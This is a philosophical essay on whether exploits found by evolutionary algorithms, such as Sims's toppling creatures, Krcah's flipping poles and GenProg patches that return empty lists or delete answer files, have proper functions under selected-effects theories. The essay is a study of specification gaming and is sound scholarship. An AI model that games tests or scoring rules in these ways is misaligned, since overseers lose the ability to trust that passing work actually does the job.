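# Exploits Found by Evolutionary Algorithms and Whether They Have Proper Functions

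## Selected-effects theories of function and how evolutionary algorithms work

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer program that searches for solutions to a problem by repeatedly copying candidate solutions with small changes and keeping or multiplying the ones that score best. Engineers use these programs to find designs, and biologists use them to study evolution in a setting simpler than nature. In engineering, the score comes from a fitness function, a rule the experimenter writes to stand in for what they want. The rule often matches that goal only loosely. The algorithm can then produce exploits, which are solutions that score very well in a way the experimenter did not intend, through a bug in the simulator or a gap in the rule.

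Engineers mostly treat exploits as faults to fix, but exploits are also a test case for philosophers of biology. According to the selected-effects theory, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it in the past. Hearts are for pumping blood because pumping kept earlier hearts in the lineage. Evolutionary algorithms literally copy, vary and select programs, and an exploit can be the reason a program's ancestors were copied. A quick application of the theory therefore implies that when an evolved program scores well by using a bug, using the bug is its function. Most experimenters would disagree. Who is right depends on which version of the theory one holds and on some details of how the algorithm ran.

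### What a claim about function has to do

The biologist Tim Caro and his colleagues argued in 2014 that the function of zebra stripes is to deter biting flies. Justin Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, uses this example to show what philosophers want from a theory of function. The finding is contested, but Garson's reasoning does not depend on whether it is correct.

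First, the claim explains why the trait is there. Zebras have stripes because stripes deter flies. Taken at face value this is odd, since deterring flies is an effect of having stripes, and effects do not normally bring about their own causes. Selected-effects theorists remove the oddity by spreading the story over generations. Earlier stripes deterred flies, striped zebras therefore left more offspring than plain ones, and today's zebras inherited the stripes. An effect of past stripes explains present stripes. (It explains only why stripes are common among zebras. Garson, in a later statement of the theory, doubts that selection explains why any particular zebra has them.)

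Second, the claim allows a trait to have a function it cannot perform. A heart in cardiac arrest still has the function of pumping blood, which is why a doctor can say that something has gone wrong with it. The heart keeps this function because its function depends on what past hearts did, not on its present condition. Philosophers call functions "normative" because they allow for this kind of failure, and Garson means nothing ethical by the word.

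A trait's history also distinguishes its functions from lucky accidents. Noses hold up glasses and zebras' stripes entertain tourists, but neither trait spread because of that effect. A function that meets these requirements is a proper function, meaning something the trait is supposed to do but can fail to do.

### Four definitions

The modern debate about functions began with Larry Wright in 1973. He proposed that an organ X has the function Z when "X is there because it does (results in) Z", in the short form Ruth Millikan quotes in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989). In *Functions* (1993), Peter Godfrey-Smith judged that much of the next twenty years' work refined Wright's idea, although several of the people refining it denied doing so.

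Millikan is one of the deniers. Her complaint concerns the word "because". Wright did not want it to mean "because things like X did Z in the past"; he wanted to leave room for X to be there now because Xs do Z now. She cannot see how a truth about the present could cause something to exist in the present, so her own definition refers to the past outright. Roughly, an item has F as a proper function if it meets one of two conditions:

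- It is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier items that performed F, partly thanks to the properties that the copying passed on, and it exists because of those performances. This is a direct proper function.
- It is the product of some device that itself has F as a proper function, and that normally gets F done by producing items of this sort. This is a derived proper function.

Hearts and instinctive behaviours are clear examples of things with direct proper functions. A synapse, a junction between nerve cells, can have a derived one. Synapses do not copy themselves, but if a mechanism in the brain has the function of producing synapses that do a certain job, a synapse it produces can have that job as a derived function. Millikan holds that conscious intentions also have proper functions, which match what the person intends, so tools can inherit functions from their makers. A device built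 to open cans on a wholly new principle, with no earlier model to copy, may still be a can opener even if it never opens a can.

Millikan's definition implies that if scattered molecules happened to form an exact double of a living person, the thing in its chest would have no function. It would beat and move blood like a heart, but it would have no history. Many readers take this as a refutation. Millikan replies that her definition is theoretical, like the chemist's definition of water as H2O. Such a definition can overrule first impressions, such as the impression that fool's gold is gold. Also, nothing in the actual world as well engineered as a heart lacks the right history.

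Karen Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (2022, first published in 1991) gives a similar definition, on which a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection selected it, but she defends it as an analysis of what biologists mean by the word. In her fuller definition, a trait's function is what earlier traits of the same type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes and thereby caused selection of the underlying genotype. This definition applies easily to hearts and stripes but awkwardly to computer programs, which have no genes unless a list of numbers in memory counts as genes.

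Garson loosens the definition. In natural selection, trial-and-error learning and antibody selection, the members of a population differ, and some are copied more than others because of those differences. He sees no reason why only natural selection should create functions. He also drops the requirement of copying. On his generalized selected-effects theory, a function of a trait is an activity that caused the trait's differential reproduction or differential retention (outlasting its rivals) within a population. Garson has since spelled out what counts as a population, mainly to avoid assigning functions to piles of rocks.

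The choice among these definitions matters for evolved programs. Millikan's definition allows copying in any medium, and she explicitly means it to cover artifacts. Neander's applies only if the process inside the computer is natural selection. Garson's has the most inclusive notion of selection, but he presents it as a theory of biological functions and says that failing to capture the functions of artifacts would not count against it. An evolved program is arguably both a product of selection and a tool that somebody wanted.

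### Selection for, selection of, and the weaker sense of "function"

All four definitions need a way to identify which of a trait's effects caused it to be selected. Hearts pump blood and also make thumping noises, and every heart that was selected did both. Elliott Sober distinguishes "selection for" an effect from "selection of" it. There was selection for pumping, because pumping caused survival and reproduction, but there was only selection of thumping, because the noise merely accompanied the pumping.

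Sober illustrated the distinction between "selection of" and "selection for" with a child's toy, which Marc Artiga (2011) describes in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*. The toy is a cylinder divided into three levels by two perforated layers, with bigger holes in the upper layer than in the lower. Someone puts in small red balls, medium blue balls and large yellow balls, and shakes it. The red balls end up at the bottom. There has been selection of red balls and selection of small balls, since they are the same balls, but selection for smallness only. We can tell which property mattered by considering balls that have just one of the two. A large red ball would have stayed at the top, while a small green one would have dropped to the bottom.

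The test works well on the polar bear's thick coat, which is both warm and heavy. Selection would not have favoured a heavy coat that wasn't warm, but it would still have favoured a warm coat that was light. So there was selection for warmth but only selection of weight.

The matter is less clear when the rival descriptions are more closely related, such as "warm" and "good for the bear's fitness". A coat that was warm but did nothing for fitness would not have spread, and a coat that improved fitness without being warm would have. By the same test, the coat's function is to be good for fitness, and so is every other trait's in nature, which is useless as an answer. The philosophers Goode and Griffiths concluded that the test compares only properties at the same level of explanation. Nobody has to choose, for example, between saying that a toy selects for red and saying that it selects for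 colour. Artiga objects that the two cases differ. Whatever is red must be coloured, so one cannot ask what would happen if something were red but not coloured, whereas a coat can be warm without helping the bear. He agrees that it is a mistake to stretch the test this far, but he does not think that talk of levels explains why.

"Function" also has a much weaker sense, and mixing it with the proper sense causes a good deal of confusion. Garson's *How to be a function pluralist* distinguishes the question "why is it there?" from the question "how does it work?". When Kathleen Prudic and her colleagues studied the function of eyespots on butterfly wings, they wanted to show how eyespots help butterflies survive now, by drawing attacks away from vital organs. They took no stance on how eyespots evolved. This is the causal-role sense of function, which goes back to the philosopher Robert Cummins.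 In this sense, a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of a larger system that researchers have chosen to study. To use Millikan's example, the function of clouds in the water cycle is to produce rain. But clouds have no purpose, and a cloud that produces no rain is not defective.

Whether an exploit has a function in the causal-role sense is easy to answer once the capacity under study is specified. The exploit contributes to getting a high score, but little or nothing to doing the job the experimenter had in mind. There is a real dispute about what the program is for only when "function" means proper function.

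### How an evolutionary algorithm works

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes the basic procedure of an evolutionary algorithm. The program starts with a population of candidates, each a data structure in memory, often filled with random values. It runs every candidate and scores it with the fitness function. If the aim is a robot that walks, the score might be the distance covered before the robot falls. The program then picks parents, favouring high scorers, and copies them. It mutates the copies by changing a few elements at random, and may also mix parts of two parents. The copies form the next generation, which the program scores in the same way.

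An invented example with small numbers shows the steps and also how an exploit gets going. Suppose an experimenter wants a controller for a cleaning robot. The room holds ten units of dust, and a sensor on the wall records how much is left. A controller has three settings: how much the robot cleans, how far it blocks the sensor, and whether it beeps. Each unit of cleaning removes one unit of dust. Each unit of blocking hides two units of dust from the sensor. Beeping affects nothing. The fitness function is ten minus the dust recorded, which comes to:

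score = cleaning + 2 × blocking

Every generation has four candidates. The two best become parents, and each produces one exact copy and one copy with a single setting changed by one step.

| Generation | Candidate | Origin | Cleaning | Blocking | Beep | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | random | 4 | 0 | off | 4 |
| 1 | B | random | 2 | 0 | off | 2 |
| 1 | C | random | 1 | 2 | on | 5 |
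| 1 | D | random | 0 | 1 | off | 2 |
| 2 | A | exact copy of A | 4 | 0 | off | 4 |
| 2 | E | A with less cleaning | 3 | 0 | off | 3 |
| 2 | C | exact copy of C | 1 | 2 | on | 5 |
| 2 | F | C with more blocking | 1 | 3 | on | 7 |
| 3 | C | exact copy of C | 1 | 2 | on | 5 |
| 3 | H | C with more blocking | 1 | 3 | on | 7 |
| 3 | F | exact copy of F | 1 | 3 | on | 7 |
| 3 | G | F with less cleaning | 0 | 3 | on | 6 |

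The average score rises from 3.25 to 4.75 to 6.25, while the average amount of dust removed rises from 1.75 to 2.25 and then falls to 0.75. An experimenter who watched only the score would think the run was going well. Two rounds of selection have eliminated the line of A, the best cleaner, and everything left in the population descends from C.

Every controller in the third generation also beeps. There has been selection of beeping but not selection for it, because C would still have scored 5 and become a parent if it had blocked the sensor silently. If it had beeped without blocking the sensor, it would have scored 1 and come last.

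### Do the steps meet the conditions of the theory?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* lists three standard conditions for natural selection: variation, the inheritance of some of that variation, and a struggle for existence that favours some variants over others. Lehman and colleagues cite similar conditions from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who requires replication, variation and differential fitness but does not require any particular material.

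In the cleaning robots, the random start and the mutations supply variation. Copying supplies inheritance, which creates the kind of lineage that Millikan's first condition requires. The choice of parents makes some candidates leave more copies than others. Scoring is just as necessary, because it makes that difference depend on what the candidates do. If the program chose parents at random, one lineage might still take over the population by chance, and every survivor might still block the sensor, but they would not have survived because they blocked it. Blocking the sensor would then have no function, because nothing would have been selected for.

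In the first generation, C blocks the sensor because a random number came out that way. On Millikan's definition, its blocking has no direct function yet, for the same reason that the accidental double's heart has none. The blocking done by C's exact copy in the second generation does have a function, because the copy exists as a result of how the original's blocking affected the score. The extra unit of blocking in F is another accident, but it is part of a selected trait by the time G inherits it.

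On the most direct reading, then, the function of G's blocking is to make the sensor record less dust. The function could also be described as "blocking the sensor" or "raising the score", and the three descriptions are related much as "warm" is to "good for fitness". There may be no clean way to choose among them, but no choice would help the experimenter much, because none of the three amounts to cleaning the room.

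The concept of malfunction also applies to G's blocking, with an uncomfortable result. If somebody moves the sensor up to the ceiling, where G can no longer block it, G's blocking fails to do what it is supposed to do. It then malfunctions in the same sense as a heart in cardiac arrest, even though the experimenter is delighted that it fails.

Under Millikan's second condition, the experimenter's intention may still give the controllers a function. The experimenter intended to get a robot that cleans, and set up the algorithm as a means to that end. If the intention has the proper function of producing a robot that cleans, and the algorithm inherits that function, then the controllers it produces may inherit it too. G would then have a derived function of cleaning, which it fails to perform, and a direct function of fooling the sensor, which it performs well. Millikan allows that an item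 can have a derived function it cannot perform, since the device that produced it may have been working under abnormal conditions. The two functions can also conflict without contradiction. Garson notes that Millikan has discussed similar conflicts in language, where a phrase has one standard function and a speaker uses it sarcastically for a contrary one. Millikan's definition does not settle which of G's two functions answers the ordinary question of what G is for.

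Some philosophers would deny that copying and sorting are enough to create purposes. Garson reports an example from Kenneth Schaffner that comes close to an evolutionary algorithm, in which a machine clones ball bearings. By an accident of the machine's design, smooth bearings fall more easily into certain gaps, and the machine duplicates whatever falls in. After a while most of the bearings are smooth. Schaffner thinks nobody would want to say that smoothness has a function here. If he is right, copying and sorting are not sufficient, and a defender of functions in evolved programs has to say what the programs have that the ball bearings lack. Appealing to the fact that someone built the algorithm on purpose would bring the designer's intention back into the theory, and with it the experimenter's claim that the robot was meant to clean.

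### Selection with and without a scoring rule

The selection described so far resembles animal breeding. Lehman and colleagues compare a fitness function to a horse breeder who mates the fastest horses. The criterion reflects a human goal, although the program applies it automatically. They contrast this with experiments that have no explicit fitness function or target, where digital organisms compete for limited resources, such as the processor time they need to copy their own code or the storage space to hold it. Only organisms that secure enough of these resources leave descendants.

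Selected-effects theorists have a reason to think that the first kind can also produce real functions, rather than mere reflections of what the experimenter wanted. Garson insists that functions do not depend on anyone's present interests or values, even where minds take part in the selecting, as when animals choose mates or people select among artifacts. Once made, those choices are facts about the history of selection. On this view, the direct function depends on what the fitness function caused to be copied, not on what its author hoped it would measure. Exploits are the cases in which these differ.

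The lack of a scoring rule changes what an exploit can be. An organism that competes for processor time has no score to inflate, but it can still reproduce in a way the experimenter did not foresee. An experimenter who wants to prevent this has to change the conditions the organisms live in.

### The 2018 collection

Much of the evidence about exploits comes from the same paper by Lehman and colleagues. Before it appeared, researchers mostly passed such stories on by word of mouth. The organizers asked for anecdotes on digital evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes, which represent the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so the accounts are first-hand. The paper sorts the anecdotes into four groups. Exploits fall mainly into two of them, misspecified fitness functions and unintended debugging (where evolution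 exposed previously unknown errors in software or hardware). The other two groups contain solutions that exceeded the experimenters' expectations and solutions that resemble ones found in nature.

These stories are good evidence that exploits happen and of how particular ones worked, because the people who tell them ran the experiments and had every reason to track down what had gone wrong. They are nearly worthless for estimating how often exploits happen. The organizers asked for surprises, people with a good story were the most likely to answer, and the organizers then picked what they call a "greatest hits" collection, with no count of the runs in which the robot did what was intended.

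Lehman and colleagues describe the collection as fact-checked, but they also say that most unexpected results of this kind had never been published, so there may be little independent record to check for many of the stories. They acknowledge that surprise is subjective and warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome obvious once someone has explained it. Hindsight bias hardly matters for questions about function, because whether anyone could have foreseen the blocking of a sensor has no bearing on whether it caused the copying.

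The more serious limit is that a function depends on a lineage, while an anecdote usually describes only the final result. This is less of a problem for evolved programs than for zebras, because somebody wrote down the fitness function. From the fitness function and the final solution, one can often infer with some confidence which effects led to a program's ancestors being copied. This is still an inference, and a striking feature of the winning program may have had nothing to do with its success, like the beeping of the cleaning robots.

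## Virtual creatures that fell over instead of walking

Karl Sims, a computer-graphics researcher, evolved virtual creatures made of blocks. When he first tried to get them to move over land, they fell over. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) presents the project on video. Sims ran an evolutionary algorithm on populations of several hundred creatures, with separate runs for tasks such as swimming and moving over land. The program built each creature from coded instructions.

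The instructions set the size of each block, the joints between blocks, and a small network of computing elements that drives the joints, so body and controller evolve together. The instructions can also repeat a block, so changing one number may turn a single block into a stack.

According to Lehman and colleagues, the fitness of each of Sims's land creatures was its average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped the creatures would evolve limbs or move like snakes. Instead, he got tall, rigid bodies that fell over, and some that somersaulted to travel further.

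A rough calculation helps to explain this. Imagine an even column of height h whose foot grips the ground. While it stands, its centre of mass is directly above the foot. Once it lies flat, its centre of mass is h/2 to one side. Over ten seconds that gives:

average speed = (h/2) ÷ 10 = h/20 per second

A four-metre column that falls over scores 0.2 metres per second, and an eight-metre column scores 0.4. If a column of height h keeps turning, pivots over its head and lands flat again, its centre of mass travels 3h/2 and the score triples. Every small increase in height therefore raises the score immediately, even in a creature with no working controller. Walking requires both limbs of a usable shape and a controller that moves them in a usable order.

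The creatures that fell over broke no law of physics, unlike some of Sims's swimmers, which twitched small body parts to exploit an error in the simulation. Anything tall stores energy that it releases when it falls, and the test started every body upright without penalising height. Sims fixed this by switching off friction and the creature's muscles before scoring began, until its centre of mass had sunk to a stable low point. Without friction, nothing pushes a toppling column sideways, so its foot slides out and its centre of mass drops straight down. In contests where two creatures competed for a cube, he also made the taller ones start further away, to discourage them from winning by falling onto it.

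### Krcah's jumpers

Peter Krcah later built on this work with a different simulator and tried to breed creatures that jump. Lehman and colleagues describe two rounds of experiments.

In the first round, a creature's score was the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Typical winners were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but occasionally the winner was a tall tower that did not move at all. If weight is evenly spread, a 15 cm creature's centre of gravity starts at 7.5 cm and the jump raises it to 14.5 cm. A motionless tower 29 cm tall gets the same score.

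Krcah then changed the rule. The score became the greatest height reached by the block that had been lowest at the start, which is worth nothing to a tower that stands still. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times as high as before. On paper this looked like a great success. When Krcah watched them, he saw long thin poles, each with a few large blocks at the top like a head. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. The foot was the block that counted, so the score was enormous although nothing had jumped. (A rule that followed whichever block was lowest at each moment would have given the flip very little, because by the time the foot is high the head is near the ground.)

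These experiments are a good first real case to apply the selected-effects theory to, because it is easy to see what went wrong in them.

### From an accident to a function

Suppose no creature in one of Sims's early populations is taller than it is wide. A mutation then gives one new creature a stiff body five blocks high. It topples during its test and beats most of the others, so the program copies its instructions.

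When this creature first topples, its height has no function, because a random change produced it and no earlier fall helps to explain it. Blocking the sensor had no function in the first generation of cleaning robots for the same reason. The creature's offspring are tall because its fall earned a high score, so their height has a function, even if their bodies are identical to their parent's.

Sims's program complicates this because it kept the best fifth of each population alongside their offspring, so the first tall creature could still be present in the next generation. On Garson's theory, outlasting rivals can confer a function, so the survivor's height may have acquired one. Millikan's definition requires a copy, and the survivor was not copied from anything tall. After one round of selection, a parent and child in the same population could have identical bodies, but on her view only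 the child's height would have a direct function. It is odd for a function to depend on this difference, though no odder than her verdict on the accidental double of a living person.

Some critics think that a new trait should not need a history of selection to have a function. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, reports a related objection to Millikan from Krohs. Krohs argues, based on evolutionary developmental biology, that environmental factors can produce new traits without selection for those particular traits. If such a trait is useful from the start, it may seem to have a function from the start.

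The falling creatures give some reason not to assign a function to a trait when it first appears. Few people would say that the first tall body's height was for toppling, since it just happened to topple. If the mutation had instead produced the first legs that carried a creature along, many people would say at once that the legs were for walking. But both mutations are accidents that raise the score, so they are alike in every respect that matters to selection. The difference is that Sims wanted legs. People's readiness to give the first legs a function therefore probably comes from knowing what he wanted, and it is little evidence about new traits in general.

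A function can end as well as begin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes Neander and Rosenberg's procedure for finding both points, which is to cut the trait's line of descent wherever selection for the effect in question starts or stops. For the tall bodies, the first cut comes between the original mutant and its offspring. Selection continues even after every creature is tall, because new mutations keep arising. A mutant with a foot so broad that it never topples, for example, scores nothing, and the program discards it. If the same population keeps evolving after Sims changes the test, the second cut comes at that change, because toppling then scores nothing.

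### Falling, moving or scoring

So a tall body in the third or fourth generation has a function, but it is harder to say which. A tall, stiff body topples, toppling carries it quickly across the ground, its speed gives it a high score, and the score leads the program to copy it. Sober's distinction between selection for and selection of excludes a useless knob on the creature's side, which was copied only because it came with the height. But the distinction doesn't settle which of these steps is the function, because each of them helped cause the copying.

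Biological examples have the same structure. Neander imagines a gene that alters an antelope's haemoglobin so that the animal takes up more oxygen. The antelope can then move to higher ground and find richer summer pasture, which improves its health and its chances of surviving and breeding. Selection favoured the altered haemoglobin for all of these effects.

Philosophers have argued about this problem mostly using the example of a frog, which feeds by snapping its tongue at anything suitably small, dark and moving. They disagree about whether the brain signal that triggers the snap means "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing". The answer determines when the frog has made a mistake. Snapping at a black pellet that someone rolls past is a mistake on the first two readings but not on the third.

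The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot settle whether a frog's signal means "fly" or "small, dark, moving thing". He supposes that the two reliably went together where frogs evolved, so snapping at one was as good for a frog as snapping at the other. We can describe the function either way, and if the meaning of the signal depends on which description we choose, nature has not fixed it. The usual reply is Sober's distinction between properties that cause an organism's success and properties that merely accompany those causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this distinction is correct but not enough to answer Fodor, because the frog got fed by detecting small, dark, moving things, so both the detecting and the feeding helped cause its success.

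Millikan answers by looking at whatever uses the signal, which in the frog is its system for catching prey. She asks what had to be true on past occasions for the use of the signal to help such systems persist. There had to be food where the frog snapped, so the signal means food. Critics reply that much else had to be true too, such as the fly being free of infection and no crow standing nearby. They worry that her method gives the signal an absurdly specific meaning, such as "uninfected food with no crow around". Millikan does have an answer for conditions that never change, such as gravity and oxygen, which are not part of the signal's meaning because they do not vary with it.

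Neander starts instead with what the frog's visual system can respond to, which is size, darkness and movement. It cannot detect nutritional value, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. On her account, the signal therefore means something small, dark and moving, and a frog that snaps at a pellet makes no mistake. Frogs can still make mistakes, as when one with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, tries to catch the experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

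This dispute concerns what a signal represents, and a tall stack of blocks represents nothing. The two methods can still be tried on it.

Neander's method favours the early steps. A tall, narrow body responds to gravity by toppling, but it does not respond to its score, which the program calculates from the test. This suggests that the height is for toppling, and that a mutant that stands firm on its broad foot is malfunctioning. However, her argument applies only loosely here, because it excludes *causes* that a system could not detect, whereas speed and score are *effects* of the body, and tall bodies tended to produce both. Limiting the function to toppling requires the further claim that a part's function is only what the part itself does, not what follows from it.

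Millikan's method follows the chain of effects further. A fall helped the line continue only if it carried the body across the ground, since a body that crumpled on the spot scored nothing. So the height is for moving the body quickly, and toppling is how it does so. But the movement also had to raise the score, so Millikan needs a reason to stop at movement. With the frog, she can stop at food because a prey-catching system evolved along with the signal and uses it to get food. Nothing comparable evolved along with the tall bodies. Only the scoring rule, which Sims wrote, makes use of their movement.

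The three descriptions give different verdicts once the test changes:

| What happens to a tall body | Function is toppling | Function is moving fast | Function is raising the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It falls during the scored ten seconds | performs | performs | performs |
| It settles without friction before scoring, as in Sims's fix | performs | fails | fails |
| It falls with friction on, but before scoring starts | performs | performs | fails |

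Goode and Griffiths regard this indeterminacy as real but harmless, because one can describe the same selection process more or less abstractly. That is right about hearts, where a cardiologist and a lung specialist may describe the function differently without disagreeing. It is less clearly right about Sims's creatures, because the first column and the other two imply opposite answers about whether his fix made the tall bodies malfunction.

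"Raising the score" is the weakest of the three descriptions because it fits every trait that selection favoured, just as "good for fitness" does in the case of the polar bear's coat. The choice between the other two depends on what one wants to compare. A falling column and a good pair of legs have the same function if that function is moving the body fast, but different functions if the column's function is toppling. The same choice arises in Krcah's second experiment, where a flipping pole and a jumping leg both lift the block that was lowest at the start, but only the pole does it by turning the creature upside down. The narrower description is more useful for explaining why a run produced columns when legs would also have scored.

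Because the theory describes functions as things that traits *do*, Krcah's motionless towers can have functions only if holding weight high up counts as doing something. This seems acceptable, since a skull protects a brain mainly by staying in place.

### Did selection favour walking?

One might reject all three descriptions because Sims was trying to evolve walking. On this view, the tall creatures have the function of walking but fail to perform it, as a heart in cardiac arrest fails to pump. Sims even describes the creatures in his video as having been "selected for swimming, walking, jumping, following, or competing".

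The comparison with the heart does not work. Selection can favour hearts for pumping only if some hearts pump, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in discussing a different theory. Earlier hearts pumped and were selected for it, but the program copied the tall creatures' parents and grandparents because they fell, and it copied none of their ancestors for walking. The tall creatures may get some function from Sims's intention, but they have no direct function of walking.

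A creature could fail in the way the defender has in mind. Suppose a long line of creatures has crawled on four legs, and a mutation disconnects the controller of the latest one, so it lies still for its ten seconds. Its legs have the function of crawling but fail to perform it. A falling column has a different history from this creature, and would even if both got the same score.

Lehman and colleagues describe what the creatures became but not their line of descent, so some distant ancestor may have shuffled along a little before tall bodies took over. Such an ancestor would not help the defender much. An emu's wings descend from wings that selection favoured for flight, but hardly anybody thinks flight is still their function. Godfrey-Smith and Griffiths account for such cases by letting only recent selection fix a trait's function, and recent selection in the tall creatures favoured falling.

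The word "walking" is also ambiguous. Sims used it loosely, for any way of getting about on land, and after the fix he accepted creatures that shuffled, hobbled, rocked themselves forward by waving a limb, or moved like inchworms. If "walking" covers any travel over the ground, then selection did favour something close to walking in the first experiments, but the fallers were good at it, so the defender can no longer say that they failed. If it means walking on legs, then the fallers did fail to walk, but selection never favoured walking in their line. Nor did it favour walking in the line of the inchworms, which Sims counted as successes. He objected to the fallers because they travelled only on the energy of their starting height and stopped once it was used up, which did not affect the original score.

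## Program repairs that passed the tests without repairing

Each of Sims's falling creatures earned its own score, and its height did not raise its competitors' scores. In an experiment on repairing software, one evolved program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and its competitors then scored perfectly too. On the selected-effects theory, an effect becomes a function only if it makes a difference to what gets copied. Deleting the files raised scores, but because competitors also benefited, it may not have affected which programs were copied.

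### How GenProg repairs programs

*Current challenges in automatic software repair* (Le Goues, Forrest and Weimer, 2013) describes GenProg, a system that evolves patches for faulty programs. The user supplies the faulty program and a set of tests. The program fails at least one test because of the bug and passes the rest, which cover what it must keep doing. Each candidate in the population is a patch, a list of edits to the original program. An edit deletes, inserts or replaces a statement, and GenProg takes every inserted statement from somewhere else in the same program.

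GenProg scores a patch by applying it, running the tests and counting how many the patched program passes, usually giving more weight to tests that expose the bug. A patch that stops the program from compiling scores zero. GenProg chooses parents by tournament, drawing a few patches at random and keeping the best one. It then swaps parts of the parents' edit lists, mutates both parents and offspring, and scores the results. The run ends when a patch passes every test or time runs out.

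Le Goues and colleagues tried the method on 105 old bugs in eight open-source programs totaling about five million lines of code. With a limit of twelve hours per run, it repaired roughly half of the bugs.

However, GenProg's results are only as good as the tests. Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, reports an early experiment on a small web server with a security hole in its code for POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a site. The team had five tests, such as fetching the home page. GenProg closed the hole by removing support for POST requests. When the team added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

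*The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective on the project, points out that tests specify only part of what a program should do, so it is always possible to write a program that passes them and fails at the rest. But not every odd patch is an exploit. One patch for OpenLDAP, a directory server, limited the range of request tags to 127. The developers' own fix had no such limit, but OpenLDAP defines only 30 tags, so the two fixes behave identically in practice.

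### Empty lists, sleeping programs and missing answers

MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes put numbers in the wrong order. The tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's patch made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order. Weimer adds that more tests again led to a better repair.

In another project, the scoring rule limited how much processor time a program could use, to catch programs that loop forever. GenProg then produced programs that slept forever. A sleeping program waits without computing, so it never reaches the limit.

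It is less certain that selection favoured the sleeping programs. Weimer lists them alongside other nuisances, such as programs that used up memory until the operating system shut down GenProg, and programs that sent developers so much email that Amazon's cloud service suspected the team of spamming. Selection cannot have favoured shutting down GenProg, because that ends the run, so at least some items on the list are accidents of mutation. Avoiding the time limit would have helped a sleeping program only if it also passed some tests. That is possible, since a badly written test may only check that a forbidden phrase is absent from the output, but neither Weimer nor Lehman and colleagues say that it happened. There is better evidence that selection favoured a patch that made the PHP interpreter crash every time, because GenProg's testing code counted the resulting error code as a pass, which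 raised the patch's score.

In one project, the tests scored each program by how closely its output matched the ideal output, which the researchers kept in text files. According to Lehman and colleagues, many perfect scores suddenly appeared after several generations, although the programs were clearly still broken. One program had deleted the text files when it ran, and with the files missing, the scoring function gave perfect scores to that program and all the others.

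Lehman and colleagues cite Weimer's talk for the empty list and the sleeping programs. For the deletion, they cite *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code*, in which Schulte, Forrest and Weimer applied the method to Java byte code and to x86 assembly code, the low-level instructions of common processors. All three also co-authored the 2018 collection.

Weimer's slides give a slightly different account, in which the patched program deletes the trusted output and also prints nothing. The slides do not mention any competing programs. The difference could matter because, if the test treated a missing file as an empty one, the patched program would have passed while a competing program that still printed something would have failed. The deletion is a hard case for the theory only in the fuller version, where every program passed.

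GenProg stops once a patch passes every test, which complicates all of these cases. If the first patch that returned an empty list passed, GenProg never bred from it. But it gives the patch to its user, and the user's copy exists because the original passed the tests, so the copy can have a direct function on Millikan's definition. Without that copy, returning an empty list would seem to be an accident without a function, like the height of the first tall creature. Garson's theory gives the patch a function more directly, because the patch outlasted the rivals that GenProg threw away.

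### Who gains when the answers disappear

If the run continues after a perfect score, a program that returns an empty list has an advantage over a competitor that returns numbers in the wrong order. But a program that deletes the answers gives the same advantage to every competitor that GenProg scores afterwards.

The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970, makes this contrast exact. If offspring are exact copies of their parents, it says:

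change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) ÷ average of w

Here z is the trait and w is the number of copies an individual leaves. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and zero if there is no such tendency. (The full equation has a second term for differences between parents and offspring, such as those due to mutation.)

Suppose ten programs each leave copies in proportion to their score out of 10. Let z be 1 for a program with the exploit and 0 for any other, so that the average of z is the share of programs with the exploit, which starts at 0.100. The covariance of w and z is the average of w times z, minus the average of w times the average of z.

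| Case | Scores | Average score | Covariance | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program returns an empty list | one 10, nine 5s | 5.5 | 0.45 | 0.182 |
| One program deletes the answers before any scoring | ten 10s | 10 | 0 | 0.100 |
| GenProg scores the deleter fourth | 4, 5, 6, then seven 10s | 8.5 | 0.15 | 0.118 |

In the second row, deleting the answers may have doubled every program's score, but it made no difference to which programs got copied. Deletion was therefore not selected for, so it has no function. A trait that causes a high score has a function only if that score is higher than other programs' scores.

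In the third row, three programs had already received their scores when the files disappeared. The covariance is 10/10 − 8.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, and dividing by 8.5 gives a rise of about 0.018. This is a real advantage, and deletion caused it. Had the deleter left the files alone, it and the six programs after it would have got whatever scores they deserved. (GenProg's tournaments would change the size of the advantage but not its direction. In tournaments between two randomly chosen programs, with ties broken at random, the deleter's share would rise to 0.133.)

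Those six programs are free riders. Each one's share also rises from 0.100 to 0.118, and their combined share rises from 0.600 to about 0.706. Their code spreads with them, but this is selection of the code and not selection for it, because any other code in the same place in the queue would have scored 10. The seven winners differ from the three losers in their position in the queue, and only one of the winners deleted anything.

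If nobody restores the files, the deleter's advantage lasts for one generation, because the files are already missing when GenProg scores the next one. Every program then scores 10, so the covariance between deleting the files and score is zero. A mutant that has lost the deletion code does as well as its parent, whereas a mutant of Sims's tall creatures that could not topple would do worse than its parent.

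If the experimenter puts the files back before each generation, the advantage returns but shrinks as deleters become common, because one of them is then likely to run early. Suppose honest programs score 5 and GenProg tests the ten programs in random order. A single deleter's share rises on average from 0.100 to about 0.134, a gain of a third. The combined share of five deleters rises from 0.500 to about 0.523, a gain of less than a twentieth.

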